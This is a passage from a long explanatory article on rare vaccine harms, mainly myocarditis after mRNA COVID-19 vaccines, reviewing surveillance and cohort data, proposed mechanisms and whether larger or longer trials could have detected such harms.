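| 30–39 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 40–49 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50–64 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Boys aged 16 and 17 had about 80 times the expected number of cases. Publicity can't plausibly account for that, and the timing is further evidence against it. The median time from a second dose to the first symptoms was two days. In the same age group, the reporting rate was 7.3 per million after a first dose and 105.9 after a second. News coverage might lead doctors to report more cases after either dose, but they would hardly report second-dose cases fifteen times as often unless there were many more of them.

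The last row suggests that VAERS missed many cases. After a second Pfizer dose, women aged 50 to 64 had half as many reported cases as expected, probably because doctors did not report many coincidental cases, as happened with Guillain-Barré syndrome. Oster and colleagues also thought under-reporting was more likely than over-reporting, because so many of the reports they could check turned out to be real.

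### The Nordic cohort

In *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study*, Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues (2022) linked national vaccination and hospital records for 23.1 million people aged 12 or over in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, so they didn't have to rely on doctors' reports. They followed these people from late December 2020 to October 2021 at the latest, and left out anyone with a recent history of myocarditis or pericarditis. Each country ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers pooled the results.

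The study compared the rate of hospital admission for myocarditis in the 28 days after a dose with the rate in unvaccinated people, adjusting for age, sex, earlier infection, certain jobs and long-standing illnesses. These are the results for males aged 16 to 24, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Dose | Cases | Rate ratio | Extra cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose, Pfizer | 24 | 2.16 (1.40–3.33) | 1.6 |
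| Second dose, Pfizer | 37 | 5.31 (3.68–7.68) | 5.6 |
| First dose, Moderna | 5 or fewer | 2.90 (1.05–7.97) | 1.8 |
| Second dose, Moderna | 15 | 13.83 (8.08–23.68) | 18.4 |
| Moderna after a first dose of Pfizer | 17 | 35.62 (18.87–67.25) | 27.5 |

Although the study covered 23 million people, its estimate for two doses of Moderna's vaccine depends on 15 patients, so the true excess could be from 9 to 28 per 100,000. Karlstad and colleagues suggest that Moderna's vaccine may carry a higher risk because it contains more mRNA and provokes a stronger immune response, but they had no direct evidence for this.

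Doctors who had heard about the problem may also have inflated these figures by testing more young men and finding milder cases. Most young people in the Nordic countries were vaccinated between July and September 2021, well after the first news reports. The researchers argue that extra testing is unlikely to explain all the differences between doses, vaccines and age groups. The vaccinated patients also seem to have been about as ill as the unvaccinated ones, since both groups stayed in hospital for a median of four to five days.

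### The Norwegian case review

Diagnosis codes in hospital registers can be wrong, so Norwegian doctors checked them against medical records. Hagen, Vlaisavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *Myocarditis after COVID-19 mRNA vaccination in Norway*, identified 367 possible cases within 90 days of a dose, among 4.1 million vaccinated people. They reviewed 349 and attributed 177, or 51%, to vaccination. Of the rest, 64 didn't meet the definition of myocarditis, and 108 had a more likely explanation or weren't new. For example, 42 patients had developed myocarditis before their vaccination, and a doctor had entered the old code again at a check-up.

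This doesn't mean that other register studies exaggerated the risk twofold. Nearly all the outpatient diagnoses were wrong, and the reviewers confirmed only 1 in 44 of those made within 30 days. Among patients admitted to hospital within 30 days, they attributed 108 of 134 cases (81%) to the vaccine. Karlstad and colleagues had similarly counted only patients admitted within 28 days, so the review suggests that their case counts were too high by perhaps a fifth.

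The Norwegian estimate of 4.5 cases per 100,000 vaccinated people may include coincidences, because the reviewers attributed a case to the vaccine if it began within 90 days of a dose and they found no likelier cause. Counting only one 90-day period for each of the 4.1 million people gives about a million person-years. At the background rate among unvaccinated people in the Nordic cohort, about 70 cases would occur in that time without any effect of the vaccine. The number of coincidences in the estimate is probably lower, because Norway's background rate was below average and the reviewers would have found another cause for some of these patients. Still, 68 of the 177 cases began more than 30 days after a dose, when an effect of the vaccine is much less plausible than in the first week.

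### Why the published rates differ

The published rates seem highly inconsistent. *Acute Myocarditis Following COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination in Adults Aged 18 Years or Older* (Simone, Herald and colleagues, 2021) reports 5.8 cases per million second doses among members of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organisation. The highest American rate is 18 times as high. The rate among all members of Clalit, an Israeli health care organisation, falls between the two, according to a study summarised in *The benefit of vaccination against COVID-19 outweighs the potential risk of myocarditis*. The table converts the main results to cases per million.

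| Study | People counted | How cases were counted | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oster and colleagues | US boys aged 16–17 | reports within 7 days of a second Pfizer dose | 105.9 |
| Oster and colleagues | everyone vaccinated in the US, aged 12 and over | reports within 7 days of any second dose | 6.7 |
| Simone and colleagues | Kaiser members aged 18 and over | cases after a second dose | 5.8 |
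| Clalit study | all vaccinated members studied | cases after at least one Pfizer dose | 21 |
| Clalit study | males aged 16–29 | cases after at least one Pfizer dose | 107 |
| Karlstad and colleagues | Nordic males aged 16–24 | extra admissions within 28 days of a second Pfizer dose | 56 |
| Hagen and colleagues | everyone vaccinated in Norway | reviewed cases within 90 days of any dose | 45 |

Age and sex explain most of the range. The Kaiser figure is close to the American average for all ages. It is consistent with the rate of 105.9 because Kaiser's members included many women and older men, who rarely develop the illness.

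The case definition also affects how many cases a study counts. A Danish study counted only patients with raised troponin who had spent at least a day in hospital. A Norwegian study started with any diagnosis code and then excluded half the cases.

Counting cases over a longer period after vaccination includes more of them but makes the relative risk look smaller, because most cases caused by the vaccine occur in the first week. For a second dose of Pfizer's vaccine in Nordic males aged 16 to 24, the rate ratio was 12.5 over 7 days and 5.3 over 28. For Moderna's, the ratios were 38 and 14. A reader who compares a 7-day ratio from one country with a 28-day ratio from another could wrongly conclude that the vaccine was more than twice as dangerous in the first country.

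The Nordic and American data also differ on whether Moderna's vaccine is riskier than Pfizer's, and this is harder to explain. In the Nordic data, a second dose of Moderna's vaccine caused about three times as many extra cases in young men as a second dose of Pfizer's. In the American reports, the two vaccines had nearly the same rate in men aged 18 to 24. Underreporting by doctors would explain this only if they were much less likely to report cases after Moderna's vaccine. The small number of Nordic cases probably explains part of the difference, but data from Canada, France and England also suggest a higher risk from Moderna's.

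### What a trial could have found

American doctors reported about 8.5 cases of heart inflammation per million vaccinated people, averaged over all ages. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the 36,930 people who received either vaccine in the two main trials was 0.3, and there was a 73% chance of seeing none. The true rate was higher because some cases went unreported, but not by enough to change the conclusion that the trials were too small, and included too few young men, to detect the side effect.

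Even if a company had known to study only boys aged 16 and 17, at 105.9 cases per million second doses it would have had to vaccinate about 28,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. One case would prove little, so for an 80% chance of showing that the vaccine was responsible, the company would have needed nearly 75,000 vaccinated boys and as many on placebo.

Pfizer ran a separate trial in children aged 12 to 15 before vaccinations began in that age group, but gave the vaccine to only 1,131 children. The myocarditis rate later seen in American boys of that age was 1 in 14,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases in the trial would have been 0.08 even if all the children had been boys. With equal numbers of boys and girls, it would have been about 0.04, or one case in every 23 such trials. The trial found no myocarditis, but this only made rates above about 1 in 380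 unlikely.

Moderna's vaccine offered a slightly better chance of detecting the side effect. The Nordic figures imply that if all 15,210 people vaccinated in its main trial had been men aged 16 to 24, there would have been about three cases in the month after the second dose, compared with 0.2 in a placebo group of the same size. The investigators would probably have noticed several young men with inflamed hearts within days of an injection. But three cases to none would not have been statistically significant, which would have required six to none. A trial with only young men would also have provided little evidence about whether the vaccine protected the elderly, who were dying in the largest numbers.

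### Recovery

Most patients recover quickly. Oster and colleagues had clinical details for 826 patients under 30. Almost all went to hospital, usually with chest pain, and 87% of those discharged had no symptoms when they left. The most common treatment was an ordinary anti-inflammatory painkiller. In 12% of the patients with heart ultrasound results, the heart was pumping less blood than normal with each beat. Two patients needed a ventilator, and none needed a heart transplant. The reviewers confirmed no deaths from the illness in this age group, though they were still investigating two deaths and lacked the information to judge a third.

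Hagen and colleagues found similar results in Norway, where the median hospital stay was four days. Seven of the 177 patients needed intensive care, including five men under 30, all of whom survived. Two patients over 65 with other serious illnesses died, but the researchers could not establish that the vaccine was the cause. A Korean study found worse outcomes. It classed 20% of cases as severe, and 4.4% of patients died. The study included people who had received adenovirus-vector vaccines, so its results may not apply to mRNA vaccines alone.

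Vaccine-related cases generally appear milder than myocarditis caused by a virus, which leads to death or a heart transplant in up to 6% of adolescent patients. This may be partly because doctors were more likely to detect mild cases after vaccination than after an infection. In 2021 a teenager with chest pain two days after a vaccination was likely to have his troponin measured, while a teenager with the same pain after a cold might have stayed at home.

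The long-term outlook is less certain. Some patients' heart scans remain abnormal after they feel well. The most common finding is late gadolinium enhancement, bright patches that appear on an MRI after an injection of contrast dye and can indicate swelling or scarring. *Genome-wide association study of BNT162b2 vaccine-related myocarditis identifies potential predisposing functional areas*, a study of adolescents in Hong Kong, notes that these patches persisted for up to a year in some patients. Scars in the heart muscle can disturb its rhythm, but nobody knows how often these patches lead to problems decades later. According to Hagen and colleagues, longer follow-up studies have so far found low rates of readmission, heart problems and death.

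### Comparison with infection

COVID-19 also causes myocarditis, and public health officials often argued that infection was the greater danger. Joseph Wu, who directs the Stanford Cardiovascular Institute, puts the risk of myocarditis from a case of COVID-19 at about ten times the risk from an mRNA vaccination. That may be a fair average for the whole population, but the Nordic data suggest that vaccination carried the greater risk for young men.

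Karlstad and colleagues applied the same method to people who had tested positive for the coronavirus. The table shows extra cases of myocarditis per 100,000 people in the 28 days after a positive test or a vaccine dose. The vaccination figures are the sum of the estimates for the two doses.

| Exposure | All males aged 12 and over | Males aged 16–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Two doses of Pfizer's vaccine | 0.9 | 7.1 |
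| Two doses of Moderna's vaccine | 5.3 | 20.1 |
| A positive coronavirus test | 3.3 | 1.4 |

Among males as a whole, an infection carried a higher risk of heart inflammation than two doses of Pfizer's vaccine and a somewhat lower risk than two doses of Moderna's. Among males aged 16 to 24, both vaccines were riskier than an infection. The interval for infection in that group is wide, from slightly below zero to 2.9, but all of it lies below the interval for a second Pfizer dose, which starts at 3.7.

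Testing probably makes the infection figure too high. Many young people with mild infections never get tested, so the true risk per infection may be lower than 1.4. The researchers began counting in August 2020, when tests had become widely available, to reduce this problem. A hospital that tests everyone who arrives with chest pain will also link some myocarditis cases to coincidental infections.

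Even if Pfizer's vaccine had prevented every infection, and every young man would otherwise have been infected once, on these estimates it would still have caused about five times as many cases of myocarditis in males aged 16 to 24 as it prevented. The medical argument for vaccinating them in 2021 therefore had to rest on the real benefits of preventing COVID-19's other harms and protecting the people around them. A myocarditis case was usually over in days, while COVID-19 could also damage the lungs and, less often in the young, kill. But the Nordic data don't support the claim, made by some officials, that the vaccine lowered young men's risk of heart inflammation.

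The figures cover 2020 and 2021, when most of the people infected had no earlier immunity. They are of little use for judging the risks to a young man today who has already had the virus several times and is considering another dose.

### What causes the inflammation

Early theories attributed the inflammation to an allergic reaction, an excessive antibody response, or antibodies that attacked the heart by mistake. *Cytokinopathy with aberrant cytotoxic lymphocytes*, a 2023 study of patients who fell ill soon after vaccination, found no sign of any of these. It found high levels of several cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, including CXCL10.

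Wu's group proposed a fuller explanation in December 2025, described in Stanford University's *Study explains myocarditis link with mRNA COVID-19 vaccines* (2025). In this account, macrophages, immune cells that are among the first to respond to an invader, react to the vaccine by releasing the cytokine CXCL10. T cells, another kind of immune cell, respond to the macrophages' signals by releasing a second cytokine, interferon-gamma. Together, the two cytokines injure heart muscle cells and help draw more immune cells into the heart, which do further damage.

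The researchers first compared blood data from vaccinated people who did and didn't develop myocarditis, and found higher levels of both cytokines in the patients. They then tried to separate the steps in the laboratory. Human macrophages exposed to an mRNA vaccine released large amounts of CXCL10. T cells exposed to the vaccine alone made no more interferon-gamma than usual, but they made much more when the researchers put them in fluid from cultures of vaccine-treated macrophages. The macrophages must therefore have released something that activated the T cells.

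The group vaccinated young male mice to find out whether the cytokines harmed the heart. The animals' blood troponin rose, and immune cells moved into their heart tissue. Blocking the two cytokines reduced the damage while preserving most of the immune response to the vaccine. The researchers also grew small beating clusters of human heart cells. Fluid containing the cytokines made the clusters beat and contract less well, and blocking the cytokines partly restored their function.

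These experiments are good evidence that CXCL10 and interferon-gamma can cause this kind of injury, but they don't explain why it happens to so few people. Both cytokines are part of the normal defence against viruses, and nearly everyone who gets the vaccine mounts an immune response without developing chest pain. In VITT, researchers found a gene version and a mutation that patients had and other people lacked. Nobody has found anything so specific for myocarditis, although the Hong Kong group has reported preliminary genetic clues.

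Other laboratories have found different possible causes. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba found abnormal mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, in patients' heart tissue. They argue that the synthetic fats in the vaccine's lipid nanoparticles make mitochondria produce harmful forms of oxygen, which trigger a type of cell death. Both this and the Stanford mechanism could be at work, since cytokines might injure stressed heart cells more easily.

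*Combined Adaptive Immune Mechanisms Mediate Cardiac Injury After COVID-19 Vaccination* reviews several earlier attempts to reproduce the illness in mice. One group saw heart inflammation after injecting a high dose of Pfizer's vaccine into a vein, but not into a muscle. Another tried vein injections in a different strain and saw no inflammation. A third saw inflammation after muscle injections only if the mice were already inflamed for another reason. The study itself reproduced the illness by giving Moderna's vaccine to male mice of a susceptible strain. The result seems to depend heavily on the strain, sex, vaccine and dose, which is a reason to doubt that any one mouse experiment closely matches what happens in people.

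Wu's group also tested genistein, a weak oestrogen-like compound from soybeans, because oestrogen reduces inflammation and women develop myocarditis less often than men. Pretreatment with genistein prevented much of the damage in cells and mice. The mice received large amounts of a purer and more concentrated form than health food shops sell, so the experiment gives no reason to take supplements before a vaccination. A human trial would need about 440,000 boys aged 16 and 17 in each group to show that genistein halves their risk (arithmetic). Researchers could use far fewer boys if they measured small rises in troponin instead of counting myocarditis cases, but they would have to show that preventing those rises also prevents the illness.

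### Changes to the schedule and the warnings

Health authorities already had simpler ways to reduce the risk, such as waiting longer between doses than the three or four weeks used in the trials. Hagen and colleagues report that in earlier studies a longer interval cut the risk of myocarditis by up to a factor of four, without making the vaccine less effective. Norway had extended the interval for adults under 45 for logistical reasons, before anyone knew that this might lower the risk. But waiting also means that people spend longer with the weaker protection of a single dose, which matters more when infections are rising.

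Authorities could also choose which vaccine to recommend. In August 2021 Norway recommended Pfizer's rather than Moderna's for ages 12 to 17, and in September Ontario recommended Pfizer's for ages 18 to 24. By the Nordic estimates, two doses of Pfizer's vaccine gave young men about a third of the risk of two doses of Moderna's. Norway also initially offered children aged 12 to 15 only one dose. Its case review later found three vaccine-related cases in people under 18, all aged 16 or 17. Few young people had been vaccinated twice, so it is hard to say how much each of these choices contributed to the low number.

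In June 2025 the FDA required both companies to expand the warnings on their American labels. For the 2023–24 vaccines, the new text listed the rate of myocarditis or pericarditis in the week after vaccination as about 27 cases per million doses in males aged 12 to 24, and about 8 per million in everyone aged six months to 64 years. It also added information about heart scans that remained abnormal months later. The rate for young males is well below the American peak of 2021. A likely reason is that most people getting the newer vaccines had received their previous dose many months earlier.

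## Whether slower or larger trials would have found these harms

Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020 and received American authorisation nine months later. Black puts the usual time for a large vaccine trial at four to five years. So when the clots and heart inflammation became known, many people suspected that the companies had missed these side effects because they hurried.

Following the same volunteers for longer would have done almost nothing to reveal these harms. Taking the time to enrol many more would have helped, but each company would have needed hundreds of thousands of volunteers for a good chance of seeing even one case.

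### Following the same volunteers for longer

Myocarditis usually begins within days of a dose and TTS within about three weeks, so most volunteers were past the period of risk before the vaccines were authorised. At the rate later reported in the United States, the expected number of TTS cases in Janssen's trial was about 0.08, whether follow-up lasted two months or two years.

Pfizer followed its volunteers for longer. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) covers 44,165 people aged 16 or over and 2,264 aged 12 to 15, and concludes that the vaccine's safety was still acceptable. The paper came out in September, but the American reporting system had already received more than 1,200 reports of myocarditis by June.

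Long follow-up has other uses. It can reveal harms that take months to develop, and it showed that Pfizer's vaccine gradually became less protective.

Haste may have made myocarditis more common, though it isn't why the trials missed it. The companies tested doses three or four weeks apart, and later studies found less myocarditis with a longer gap. Testing a longer gap would have delayed the results by a month or two.

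### The rotavirus trials

Vaccine makers have run trials large enough to look for a rare harm. They did so after the manufacturer of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it in 1999 because it caused intussusception. About 10,000 infants had received RotaShield in trials before licensing. It caused about one extra case per 10,000 infants, so about one would be expected in the trials. *Rotavirus Vaccines* says the trials showed signs of the problem but were too small to demonstrate it.

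In May 2000, the statistician Thomas Fleming told FDA's vaccine advisers that trials of new rotavirus vaccines might need 60,000 to 100,000 people, according to Pink Sheet's *Rotavirus Vaccine Phase III Trials May Require 60,000*. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck designed a trial of that size for its vaccine, RotaTeq. The trial enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries and took four years. Most new vaccines at the time had safety data on 5,000 to 10,000 people.

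Merck designed the trial around intussusception. Infants had their first dose at 6 to 12 weeks old, when the illness is naturally uncommon and extra cases would stand out. Staff contacted parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. An independent board learned whether each confirmed case was in the vaccine or placebo group as soon as it occurred, and could stop the trial if the vaccine group had significantly more cases.

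Merck also had to show, with 95% confidence, that the vaccine multiplied the risk by no more than ten. This was hard to do with few cases, and Merck expected only eight among the first 60,000 infants. Even a split of five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group would have failed. Merck therefore planned to add infants in batches of 10,000, up to a total of 100,000, until the result was clear enough, and it needed one extra batch.

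Heyse and colleagues tested the design on simulated trials. A harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time, and a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk stopped the trial 85% to 91% of the time. A trial like this would probably have detected RotaShield's risk.

RotaTeq passed, with an estimated risk of intussusception 1.6 times that of placebo and an interval from 0.4 to 6.4. The trial of GSK's vaccine, Rotarix, enrolled 63,225 infants and found six cases in the vaccine group and seven in the placebo group. But both vaccines cause intussusception. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the excess in several high- and middle-income countries at about 1 to 6 cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the 35,000 infants who received RotaTeq in its trial would have had about 0.35 to 2 extra cases.

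Surveillance also took years to find this smaller risk. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, an American study of infants vaccinated with RotaTeq up to February 2010, four years after it was licensed, still found no increase in intussusception. Heyse and colleagues had written in 2008 that the early surveillance data confirmed the lack of an association. A 2013 Australian study cited by Black found that intussusception was 9.9 times as common as expected in the week after a first dose of RotaTeq, and 6.8 times after Rotarix. Health authorities kept recommending both vaccines because the benefits were much larger than the risk.

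The rotavirus trials succeeded in ruling out a risk like RotaShield's, but Merck and GSK knew which illness to look for, at what age and in which weeks after vaccination. Nobody in 2020 could have designed a trial around TTS, which had no name yet. A trial the size of Merck's would have given Janssen a 12% chance of seeing one more case.

### The Salk trial

The 1954 trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine is probably the best guide to how large a vaccine trial can be. In the areas that used a placebo, 200,745 children received the vaccine and 201,229 received salt water (Meier, *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*).

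Other accounts give larger figures. Meldrum (1998), in *A calculated risk*, counts 623,972 injected children, including 221,998 vaccinated in areas without a placebo group. *Fool’s-gold science* describes a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of nearly two million, but most of those children were only observed, not injected.

Like the COVID-19 trials, the trial was this large in order to measure efficacy. Polio affected about 50 in 100,000 people a year. Meier calculates that with 40,000 children in each group, a vaccine that prevented half of the cases would leave about 10 cases in the vaccinated group and 20 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

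The organisers kept the trial simple by giving the injections through schools and watching for a single disease. Each vial carried only a code number, so neither the families nor the doctors knew who had received the vaccine. Local doctors reported any illness that looked like polio, and a special group classified each case before anyone broke the code. Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes a two-month effort across 44 states.

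This table gives the number of cases expected among the vaccinated in trials of different sizes, had they been run in 2020, with the chance of at least one case in brackets. It uses the rates reported later, which were 3.8 per million for TTS after Janssen's vaccine, 9 per million for TTS after AstraZeneca's, and 8.5 per million for heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines, averaged over all ages.

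| People vaccinated | TTS, Janssen | TTS, AstraZeneca | Heart inflammation, mRNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (as for RotaTeq) | 0.1 (12%) | 0.3 (27%) | 0.3 (26%) |
| 200,745 (as for Salk's vaccine) | 0.8 (53%) | 1.8 (84%) | 1.7 (82%) |
| 300,000 | 1.1 (68%) | 2.7 (93%) | 2.6 (92%) |

A trial of Salk's size would probably have included one or two cases, and two young people with clots and low platelets might have caught a doctor's attention. But a statistically significant result would have required at least six cases in the vaccinated group and none in the control group. Even with 300,000 people vaccinated, the chance of six or more cases would have been about 5% for AstraZeneca's vaccine or an mRNA vaccine, and about 0.1% for Janssen's.

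The 1954 Salk trial also missed a serious harm, which no larger trial would have found because it came from batches made later. Soon after the vaccine's release in April 1955, some batches gave children polio because they contained live virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says that one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, had not inactivated the virus properly, and that its vaccine came off the market on 27 April after cases rose sharply.

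### What a trial of 600,000 people would have cost

If each company had enrolled 600,000 people and vaccinated half of them, its trial would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 recipients.

Black puts the cost of a large trial at up to €150 million. If that pays for 70,000 participants, a trial of 600,000 would cost about €1.3 billion. The Salk trial had direct costs of just over $5 million, or roughly $50 million in 2020 prices, so a much simpler trial might be far cheaper. Governments could have paid even €1.3 billion during the pandemic.

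Vaccine supply would not have been a lasting obstacle either. A trial of a two-dose vaccine would have needed 600,000 doses, and another 600,000 if the placebo group was vaccinated later. Americans received about 296 million mRNA doses by June 2021. Doses would have been harder to spare in autumn 2020, when factories were only starting up.

The delay would have been a much bigger problem. Moderna took about three months to enrol 30,000 people, and at that pace enrolling 600,000 would have taken five years. With ten times as many sites, enrolment would still have taken six months, so three extra months is an optimistic estimate of the delay.

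*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, or 14.4 million counting only officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The larger figure averages 1.65 million a month, so at that rate a three-month delay would have led to about 5 million more deaths. Vaccination prevented few deaths in early 2021, but a delay then would still have led to many deaths later, because every country's vaccination would have been three months behind when the delta variant arrived.

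That estimate is probably too high. The model assumes that without vaccines the virus would have spread as easily as it did in reality, although many countries had relaxed their restrictions because people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, some governments would have kept restrictions longer, which would have saved lives but caused other harms.

John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues made a much lower estimate of just over 2.5 million deaths averted up to October 2024, or one for every 5,400 doses, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million deaths (HealthDay, 2025). About 43% of these were averted before the omicron variant took over around the end of 2021, which is about 1.1 million in the first year, or 90,000 a month. At that rate, a three-month delay would have led to about 270,000 more deaths.

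Estimates for single places also vary. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* calculated that an earlier start in Brazil could have saved another 47,000 people over 60. *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, which modeled Rio de Janeiro alone, estimated that starting 30 days earlier could have prevented 31,657 deaths.

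Even the lowest estimates are far larger than the harm a bigger trial could have prevented. In the United States, 39 people vaccinated before the April pause developed TTS, and five died. With advance warning, doctors might have saved some of those who died, and officials could have offered younger women another vaccine.

This comparison applies to delaying all the vaccines for everyone. Delaying only Janssen's in the United States would have done much less harm, because mRNA vaccines were already available there. Age matters even more. Ioannidis and his colleagues attribute 90% of the lives saved to people aged 60 or over, and only 0.01%, or about 250 lives worldwide, to children and adolescents. On these figures, waiting would have been very harmful for older people but would have done fairly little harm to healthy teenagers.

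A trial of 600,000 people would also have been hard to continue long enough to find these harms. At the rate in Pfizer's trial, 300,000 people on placebo would have had about 60 cases of COVID-19 a day. The trial would have reached Pfizer's target of 164 cases in about three days, long before anyone could have counted cases of TTS. Over a period as long as Pfizer's trial, the placebo group would have had about 120 severe cases of COVID-19, while a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 would have produced about three cases among the vaccinated. A safety board is unlikely to have let the placebo group go unvaccinated until those three cases appeared.

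### The reanalysis of the mRNA trials

Some critics argue that the trials were large enough to show serious harm, and that the companies and regulators overlooked it. In *Serious Adverse Events of Special Interest Following mRNA Vaccination in Randomized Trials* (2022), Fraiman, Erviti and colleagues reanalyzed the published results of the Pfizer and Moderna trials. They counted only the kinds of serious events on a watch list that the Brighton Collaboration drew up in 2020, before the vaccines came into use.

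Fraiman and colleagues found more of these events in the vaccine groups. The excess was 10.1 per 10,000 people for Pfizer's vaccine, 15.1 for Moderna's and 12.5 for the two combined, or 1 in 800. Only the combined estimate had a confidence interval that excluded zero (2.1 to 22.9). In both trials, the excess was larger than the reduction in hospital admissions for COVID-19, which was 2.3 per 10,000 for Pfizer's vaccine and 6.4 for Moderna's. They called for formal comparisons of harm and benefit that group people by their risk from COVID-19.

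This was a legitimate analysis of randomised data, and the list, written in advance, limited the researchers' freedom to pick diagnoses that suited them. But the result looks much weaker when all serious events are counted. In Morón-Duarte and colleagues' counts for the two trials, only 2.4 more people per 10,000 had a serious event in the vaccine groups than in the placebo groups, with an interval from about −10 to 15. *Vaccines to prevent COVID-19* pooled five trials of mRNA vaccines with 75,926 participants and found a risk ratio of 1.10, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.33.

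These wide intervals don't refute the reanalysis, but if the vaccines caused 12.5 extra events of the listed kinds, vaccinated participants must have had about 10 fewer events of the other kinds, either by chance or because the vaccines prevented them.

The size of the excess also depends on how it is counted. *Expanded Spectrum and Increased Incidence of Adverse Events*, a more recent review critical of the vaccines, cites the reanalysis by Fraiman and colleagues for an excess of 18 serious events per 10,000 in Pfizer's trial. Counting people with any serious event gives an excess of about 7 per 10,000. Part of the gap exists because Fraiman and colleagues counted events, so a patient with two serious diagnoses counts twice.

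Surveillance provides a much larger test. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study reports on adverse events after COVID-19 mRNA vaccination* (2021) describes an American analysis of 6.2 million people who had received an mRNA vaccine. None of 23 serious conditions was significantly more common in the three weeks after a dose than in the following three. An excess of 1 in 800 would mean about 7,750 extra serious events among 6.2 million people. Some would be conditions that the researchers weren't monitoring, and any that began after three weeks would make the comparison less sensitive. The analysis also found no overall excess of myocarditis, although the vaccines did cause it, mainly in young men. The analysis is therefore good evidence against a common harm spread across all ages, but weaker evidence against harms confined to small groups.

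The comparison with hospital admissions understates the vaccines' benefit. Most vaccine reactions occur in the first weeks, but the trials recorded only about two months of protection, and the benefit kept growing after that. It grew fastest for the elderly, who were far more likely than the average volunteer to be hospitalized.

Even if Fraiman and colleagues were right about everything, their method would not have found the two harms that surveillance found. A reanalysis can count only cases that occurred during the trials, and the trials had recorded no myocarditis.

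They and other critics also asked the companies to release each volunteer's anonymised record, known as participant-level data. Outsiders could then count people instead of events and see whether the same patients had several diagnoses. The usual objections are that volunteers might be identifiable and that careless analysts will find false patterns. Both risks are manageable if qualified researchers get controlled access.

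Janssen's trial is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to trial records, because the company overlooked the one case of thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS) in its own. An outside researcher might have noticed it sooner.

### Losing the placebo groups

Critics also object that the companies offered the vaccine to their placebo groups soon after authorisation, which ended the comparison before researchers could use it to look for later harms. This was a scientific loss, because if vaccinated volunteers developed more of some common illness in their second year, researchers had no randomised group that had stayed unvaccinated to compare them with.

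The companies had a strong ethical reply. A 75-year-old volunteer in the placebo group could now get a vaccine with 95% efficacy from a local clinic, and asking her to go without it to preserve the data would have put her life at risk. Many volunteers would have left the trial anyway, and those who stayed would no longer have been a fair comparison group.

Some statisticians proposed a compromise called a blinded crossover. Everyone would return for a second round of injections. The placebo group would get the vaccine and the vaccinated group would get saline, and participants would not be told which they were getting. Everyone would then have been vaccinated, and researchers could still compare early with late vaccination to see how quickly protection faded.

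The crossover would also have doubled the number of vaccinated people under close observation. For Janssen, that would have raised the expected number of TTS cases from 0.08 to 0.17. Keeping the placebo groups would have helped answer questions about common illnesses and lasting protection, but it would hardly have helped detect harms this rare.

### Randomised rollout

When there isn't enough vaccine for everyone, a government could run a randomised rollout, choosing at random which people within each age group get an appointment now and which get one six weeks later. Hospital records would then show whether the first group had more of any serious illness in those six weeks. Nobody would need a placebo, and all the doses would go to people who were due to get them anyway.

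The Salk trial shows why assigning children at random is better than comparing the vaccinated with everyone else. In the placebo areas, the polio rate was 71 per 100,000 among children injected with salt water and 46 among children who had no injections. Neither group got the vaccine, but families who volunteered were better educated and better off, and Meier explains that polio was more common in such families. Comparing the vaccinated children with the uninjected ones would therefore have seriously underestimated the vaccine's benefit.

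This method would have been well suited to studying Guillain-Barré syndrome after Janssen's vaccine, because American surveillance left the rate so uncertain. If the true excess was about 15 cases per million, a rollout with roughly 600,000 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting it (our calculation). The groups would also have been comparable from the start.

The method would have been less useful for detecting TTS. At 3.8 cases per million, proof would have required about 2 million people in each group, whereas American doctors needed only six striking cases to raise the alarm. It would also have been slow to reveal myocarditis, because most countries vaccinated young men last. Participants would have known whether they had been vaccinated, so news reports could still have affected who went to a doctor. And the method only works where hospital records are linked to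 vaccination records, as in the Nordic countries.

Phased introductions without a lottery are easier to arrange. India licensed a rotavirus vaccine, ROTAVAC, after trials that were too small to assess intussusception. Researchers then monitored infants in three states during the early rollout, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that they found no increase in intussusception in the 21 days after a dose.

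Black proposes making this a formal stage. A vaccine of a familiar type would get a conditional licence after mid-sized trials, and a full licence only after surveillance of more than 100,000 recipients within two years. That would be enough to detect a harm as common as RotaShield's, but for a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 recipients, the expected number of cases would be only one.

### Larger trials and more tests in teenagers

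A larger trial would have been easiest to defend in teenagers, because they had the least to gain from early vaccination and teenage boys had the highest risk of myocarditis. But at the rate later reported in boys aged 12 to 15, Pfizer would have had to vaccinate about 112,000 of them, and give a placebo to as many others, for an 80% chance of proving the harm. Its actual trial for that age group vaccinated about a hundredth as many children.

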